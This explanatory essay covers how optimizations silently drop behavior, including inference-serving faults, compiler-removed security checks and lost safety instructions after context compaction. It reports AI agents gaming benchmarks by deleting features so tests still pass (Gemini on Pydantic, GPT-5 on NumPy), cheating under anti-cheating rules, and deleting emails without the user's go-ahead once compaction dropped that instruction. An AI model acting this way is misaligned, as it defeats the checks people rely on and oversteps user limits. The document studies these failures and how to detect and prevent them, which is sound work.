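These differences don't prove that a provider compressed the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what went wrong when a developer ran the same weights on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. At first only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The developer found three causes:

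- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying.
- It converted empty messages into a list, and the code for that list ended up in the prompt.
- It rejected tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format.

After repairs, about 1,000 calls succeeded and the F1 score was 83.6%, about the same as Moonshot's service gets against itself. But 24% of the calls still failed the format check, mostly because the model tried to use tools that weren't available for that request. Moonshot's service prevents this by blocking the tokens that would name those tools. The comparison is therefore against the whole service, including corrections that aren't part of the weights.

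Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the strange benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong settings, such as the temperature, so the new set checks settings first. It then tests image input, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers, which can reveal compression damage that does not show up in short answers. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A provider can run it before release to find faults that affect every request, but it could still miss a fault that affects only 0.8% of requests.

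### Finding faults after release

Some faults appear only under realistic traffic. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes garbled and repetitive output from the Chinese company's GLM-5 models when they handled many coding tasks at once. A test on a lightly loaded server might never produce such output. Continuous evaluation on the live service can reveal such faults if the team tests each type of hardware, server group and software version separately. OpenAI did this for the hardware that runs Codex, found that some older machines gave slightly worse results, and removed those machines.

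Testing many parts separately also produces more false alarms. If a team runs 20 comparisons a day and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get one a day on average. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the team then needs more questions to detect the same loss.

Programs can detect some symptoms without a correct answer to compare against. OpenAI traced answers that switched language mid-sentence to a sampling bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of Codex sessions. Automatic checks could scan every response for such switches, although some users ask for more than one language. Forgetfulness is much harder to detect this way.

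User reports can reveal such problems, but engineers need to connect them to a cause. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. In 2025, these limits protected users but kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they needed to reproduce. OpenAI improved its feedback command so engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it, and the team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. The team also looked for statistical links between hardware, software version and whether users kept using Codex. People stop using a product for many reasons, so the team also ran evaluations before blaming the older hardware.

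Users can also examine their own records, which avoids the privacy problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic later explained similar symptoms, although its account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. Such an analysis can show when behavior changed, but the user's tasks may have changed too.

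All these methods take time, and even a dedicated investigation can miss a fault. Fitch, a Codex user, describes one in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI released on October 1, 2025, in version 0.43.0 of Codex's command-line program. A security measure changed the settings that Codex passed to the commands it ran. Fitch found that the fault affected only release builds on computers with certain setups and produced no obvious error message. In an investigation that month, OpenAI evaluated every version from 0.40 onward but didn't find the fault. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release.

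## Which behaviors must be preserved, including safety checks

A team can check only the behavior it has thought to compare. Comparative tests record certain outputs, a proof covers the values a function returns, a reviewer looks for familiar problems, and a statistical test measures a score. An optimized version can match the original in all of these and still lose a behavior that nobody listed. Some compressed models, for example, kept their quality scores but refused fewer harmful requests.

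D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, define equivalence relative to an observer, who can see some parts of a program's state at some moments. Suppose one program sets x = 5 and y = x + 1, while another sets x = 3 and y = x + 3. Both end with y = 6, so an observer who sees only y can't tell them apart, but one who also sees x can. D'Silva and colleagues note that work on compiler correctness usually leaves the choice of observer unstated.

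### Safeguards that compilers removed

Compilers have removed security checks without breaking any rule of the programming language. In C, a pointer holds a memory address, and a null pointer is one that points to nothing. C doesn't define what happens when a program reads through a null pointer. In 2009, this caused a security hole in Linux's tun driver, which creates virtual network devices. *Could this be null?* explains the code, in which a function took a pointer named `tun` and did two things in this order:

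1. It read a field of the structure at that address.
2. It returned an error if `tun` was null.

The programmer had put the check too late. C compilers are allowed to assume that a program never does anything undefined. Step 1 is undefined if `tun` is null, so the compiler could conclude that `tun` was never null and delete step 2 as useless. Alive2's refinement rules would also allow the deletion.

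Reading from address 0 would normally cause a crash before the program reached the check, but at the time users could place their own data at that address. The read then succeeded, and without the check the kernel went on to use data an attacker had chosen. This let local users gain privileges on Linux 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1, according to *CVE-2009-1897 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The fix moves the read below the check, as Arch Linux's 2009 bug report shows. Version 2.6.30.2 also added a compiler option that keeps null checks even when they look useless.

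Checks for overflow can disappear in the same way. A programmer might write `if (x + 10 < x)` to detect a sum too large for a signed 32-bit number. For x = 2,147,483,640, the sum wraps around to −2,147,483,646 on most processors, so the test works. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may assume it never happens. Under that assumption, x + 10 is never less than x, and the compiler may delete the test. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) found code in many systems, including Linux and the database Postgres, that compilers could unexpectedly discard for this kind of reason.

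A program can also lose a safeguard without doing anything undefined. Suppose a function uses a secret key and then overwrites it with zeros so that nobody can find it in memory later. Nothing reads the zeros, so a compiler treats the overwriting as a dead store, an assignment with no effect on the result, and removes it. The GCC compiler removes dead stores by default when optimization is on. Researchers have formally proved this optimization correct, and the function still returns the same result, but the key stays in memory.

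Linux's developers had this problem in the kernel's random number generator. According to *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), they replaced the ordinary command for clearing memory with a special function that compilers should leave alone. They later had to patch that function twice, once because of GCC and once because of another compiler, Clang.

Xu and colleagues reviewed 4,827 reports and code changes and found 122 security bugs that correct compilers had introduced. In 60 of them, the compiler had removed security-related code. Another 21 exposed sensitive data, and five broke a timing guarantee. The counts cover only problems that people noticed and reported, so they don't show how often compilation introduces a security bug.

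Some properties that must be preserved are hard to check. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that a program can verify in polynomial time that removing dead stores leaves the results unchanged. Deciding whether the removal creates a new leak is much harder. For programs with finitely many states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and for programs in general no method can always decide it. Deng and Namjoshi therefore propose a cautious algorithm that keeps some stores it could safely have removed. They also show that several other compiler optimizations are secure whenever they are correct.

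### The feature that Gemini deleted from Pydantic

A published standard defines what a compiler may change, but an agent is constrained only by its instructions and whatever the acceptance check covers. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain describe how one of Google's Gemini Pro models sped up Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types. Pydantic lets a developer define a general model, such as `MyModel`, and creates specific versions of it on request, such as `MyModel[int]` for whole numbers.

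Python programs often save objects with pickle, a built-in tool that turns an object into bytes and can restore it later. Pickle saves the name of the object's class and of the module (usually a file) where Python can find it, but not the class's code. No file defines `MyModel[int]`, because Pydantic creates it while the program runs. Pydantic therefore registers each new model in the module whose code triggered its creation.

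To identify that module, Pydantic called `inspect.stack()`, which gathers information about every function call in progress. This was slow, and Pydantic needed information about only one of those calls. A developer suggested replacing `inspect.stack()` with `sys._getframe(2)`, which fetches that information directly.

Gemini's patch deleted the whole step instead. The new code didn't look for the calling module, register the model or check whether another object there already had the same name. Creating a model became almost instant, but pickling a `MyModel[int]` object now failed because pickle couldn't find the class. The benchmark's tests still passed because none of them pickled such an object.

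The new code returns a model that otherwise works, so even a large differential test could miss the loss if it compared only what the models do with data. The entry is missing from the module's list of names, and to detect that, a tester would have to inspect the list or pickle an object and restore it. A company could run the faulty version for months and discover the problem only when it adds a cache that pickles its data.

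GPT-5 removed features from NumPy in a less obvious way when it sped up the exponential function, `np.exp`, for 16-bit numbers. Only 65,536 such numbers exist, so the patch calculates all the results once and looks them up afterward. The numerical results should be correct for every 16-bit input. However, `np.exp` is a ufunc, a type of NumPy function with extra methods, and the patch replaces it with an ordinary Python function that lacks them. Code that calls one of those methods would fail.

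Shetty and Jain chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often agents delete features. Their overall rate of reward hacking can't show this either, because it also includes stored answers and other tricks. Peng and colleagues compared performance pull requests by agents and people, but didn't count removed safeguards.

### Instructions lost when conversations get shorter

Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary, which frees space and makes later requests cheaper. Researchers have measured how often agents lose safety instructions when this happens.

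After a report that an agent had deleted someone's emails, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a controlled experiment, described in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for the user's go-ahead before deleting any. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, a simple message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of these, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

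*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The models never broke a rule that was still in the conversation. After compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of cases, compared with 47% when nobody had given them the rules.

Violations rose most for company-specific rules, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number. Models have usually learned the general rules in training, whereas a company's spending limit may appear only in the conversation. Violations also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke a rule in one of 15 cases when it acted on its own summaries, and in eight of 15 when it acted on summaries by DeepSeek-V4.

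These rates may be higher than in ordinary use. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and many of the long conversations that Wang and colleagues used were made by joining unrelated ones. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 requirements. A model judge found that 81% of the requirements survived the next summary, but the losses were uneven:

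| Type of requirement | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or change | 36.8% |

An agent can often recover a requirement about a feature by reading the code it has already written, but an instruction to leave the payment system alone may exist only in the conversation.

These losses can go unnoticed in benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules and the tenth dropped nearly two, even though the instructions for writing summaries explicitly included keeping constraints. Yet starting compaction earlier, and so repeating it more often, made no clear difference to the scores. Someone who chose a compaction method by its score could easily pick one that loses rules. The missing rules did not start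 the cheating, though, since the agents that cheated began before the first summary.

The losses are fairly easy to prevent. In Chen's experiments, violations fell to zero when the software stored the rules separately and added them back after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a similar method and kept more than 90% of the instructions.

An agent can also deliberately delete an instruction when it shortens a pipeline's prompt to save money. If one request in 2,000 needs that instruction, a random sample of 150 requests has only a 7% chance of including such a request, so the shorter prompt will usually score just as well.

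### Memory, timing and failures

An optimization can cause problems without changing a program's normal output. Zhang and colleagues point out that a GPU kernel that runs twice as fast but uses three times as much memory may cause a crash when other programs also need the GPU. In their study, 28% of the best model's correct kernels raised peak memory use.

Developers often don't report what an optimization makes worse. Caching and buffering, for example, usually gain speed by using more memory. Peng and colleagues found 96 caching and buffering pull requests with reported improvements in speed, throughput or data transfer. Only 29 also included a memory figure, and in 17 of those the reported memory use had risen. The proportions were almost the same for agents and people.

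Running time can reveal secrets, as with the password check that stops at the first wrong character, so programmers often make cryptographic code do the same amount of work whatever the key is. D'Silva and colleagues give an example with two branches. One calculates k·15 + 3 for each of three parts of a key, and the other calculates 2·15 + 3 three times. A compiler removes the repetition by calculating 2·15 + 3 only once. Both branches still give the right results, but an attacker can now tell from the running time which branch ran.

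An agent might make the same change because the repeated work looks like waste. To check for this, a team can run the compiled program many times with different secrets and test whether the running times differ. Comparing the source code isn't enough, because the compiler could still remove the repetition.

Programs can also differ when something goes wrong. Suppose the reference writes 100 records to disk one at a time, and the candidate collects them in memory and writes them together. The files are identical if both programs finish, but if both crash after processing 60 records, the reference has saved 60 and the candidate none. Ordinary tests let the program finish, so a tester has to interrupt it to see the difference.

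### Old bugs that people rely on

A team that preserves everything will also preserve the reference's bugs, which some users may depend on. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a system has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises.

A Microsoft C++ library seems to have had this effect on a compiler. Its function `GetSafeHwnd` returns null when called through a null pointer. C++ leaves such calls undefined, and GCC removes null checks of this kind. Microsoft's compiler apparently keeps them for ordinary functions, although it removes them for virtual functions, which a program selects at run time. *Could this be null?* suggests that Microsoft may have kept the checks for ordinary functions partly so that its own library would still work.

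If behavior must be preserved exactly, nobody has to guess which differences matter to users. But this requirement can rule out good optimizations. If a search function has always returned equally good results in the same arbitrary order, a parallel version would have to reproduce that order, which could eliminate much of the speedup.

The alternative is to declare exceptions. Let E(x) mean that an exception covers input x, and let S be the rule that applies instead. A candidate f′ then has to meet two conditions:

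- f′(x) = f(x) whenever E(x) is false
- S(x, f′(x)) holds whenever E(x) is true

For the search function, E would cover searches with tied results, and S would require the same results, with ties in any order. Like the combined functions of Ye and colleagues, this treats some inputs separately, but it allows different answers for those inputs, which users may notice.

An agent shouldn't approve its own exceptions, because each one gives it more ways to save time. Fixing a bug in the reference first is also usually simpler than making an exception for it. The team can then tell users about the change and optimize the corrected version while preserving its behavior exactly. If something breaks, the team will know whether to undo the fix or the optimization.

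For large rewrites, Ye and colleagues suggest keeping the functions that a module offers to other code equal to the originals, but letting its internal functions change freely. This works well if other code can't reach the internal functions. In Python it usually can, so by Hyrum's law somebody may already be using them.

### A preservation list for an upload handler

Suppose a photo-sharing service asks an agent to speed up its upload handler. The handler checks that the user may add photos to an album, rejects files over 10 MB and confirms that the file is an image. It then saves the photo, makes a thumbnail, adds an entry to a security log and returns a link. Before the agent starts, the team could write a list like this:

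| Behavior | What must stay the same | A tempting shortcut | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The saved photo matches byte for byte. Thumbnail colors may differ by at most 2 levels out of 255. | Use a cruder method to shrink images | Run both versions on real and generated images, with a tolerance for thumbnails |
| Errors | Each type of bad file gets the same error code. The wording may change. | Trust the file's name instead of reading its contents | Differential fuzzing with damaged and renamed files |
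| Permissions | The user has permission at the time of each upload. | Remember the answer for five minutes | Withdraw permission between two uploads, and have a person review any change to this code |
| Logs | Every accepted or refused upload has one entry with the user and time, and no passwords. | Log only some uploads | Compare the log entries after every test |
| Limits | No file is larger than 10 MB, and no upload uses more than 1 MB of memory. | Load the whole file before checking its size | Try files at the limit and one byte over, then measure memory during many uploads at once |
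| Failures | An interrupted upload leaves no partial photo and no working link. | Return the link before saving the photo | Stop the program, fill the disk and cut the connection at random moments |

The list already contains two declared exceptions, for thumbnail colors and the wording of error messages. Everything else has to match exactly or stay within a fixed limit.

The permissions check needs a series of requests because each upload may look correct when tested alone. If the candidate caches permissions for five minutes, a user who loses access at noon could still upload photos until 12:05. A test that restarts the service before every request would not reveal this. If one small function decides who may upload, based only on the user's role and the album's settings, the team could also require a proof that the candidate's version of it is equivalent to the original.

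The memory limit needs a test with many simultaneous users. If the reference reads files in 64 KB pieces, 500 simultaneous uploads need about 32 MB for those pieces. A candidate that loads each 10 MB file whole needs 5 GB. This candidate may return the same links and run faster in a test with one user, then crash when many people upload at once.

The team can test the list itself with a form of mutation testing, removing one safeguard at a time from a copy of the reference and running all the checks. For example, if the copy without the permission check passes, the team needs a better test for permissions.

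This method can't reveal behaviors missing from the list. A reviewer can look for them by asking what each line the candidate deletes or bypasses was for. In Pydantic, this would have led the reviewer to the registration code, even if nobody had thought of pickling. The team can then add the behavior to the list and write a test for it.

The list should be in a project file that the agent can reread, because compaction may remove it from the conversation. The team should run the checks from a separate copy that the agent can't edit.
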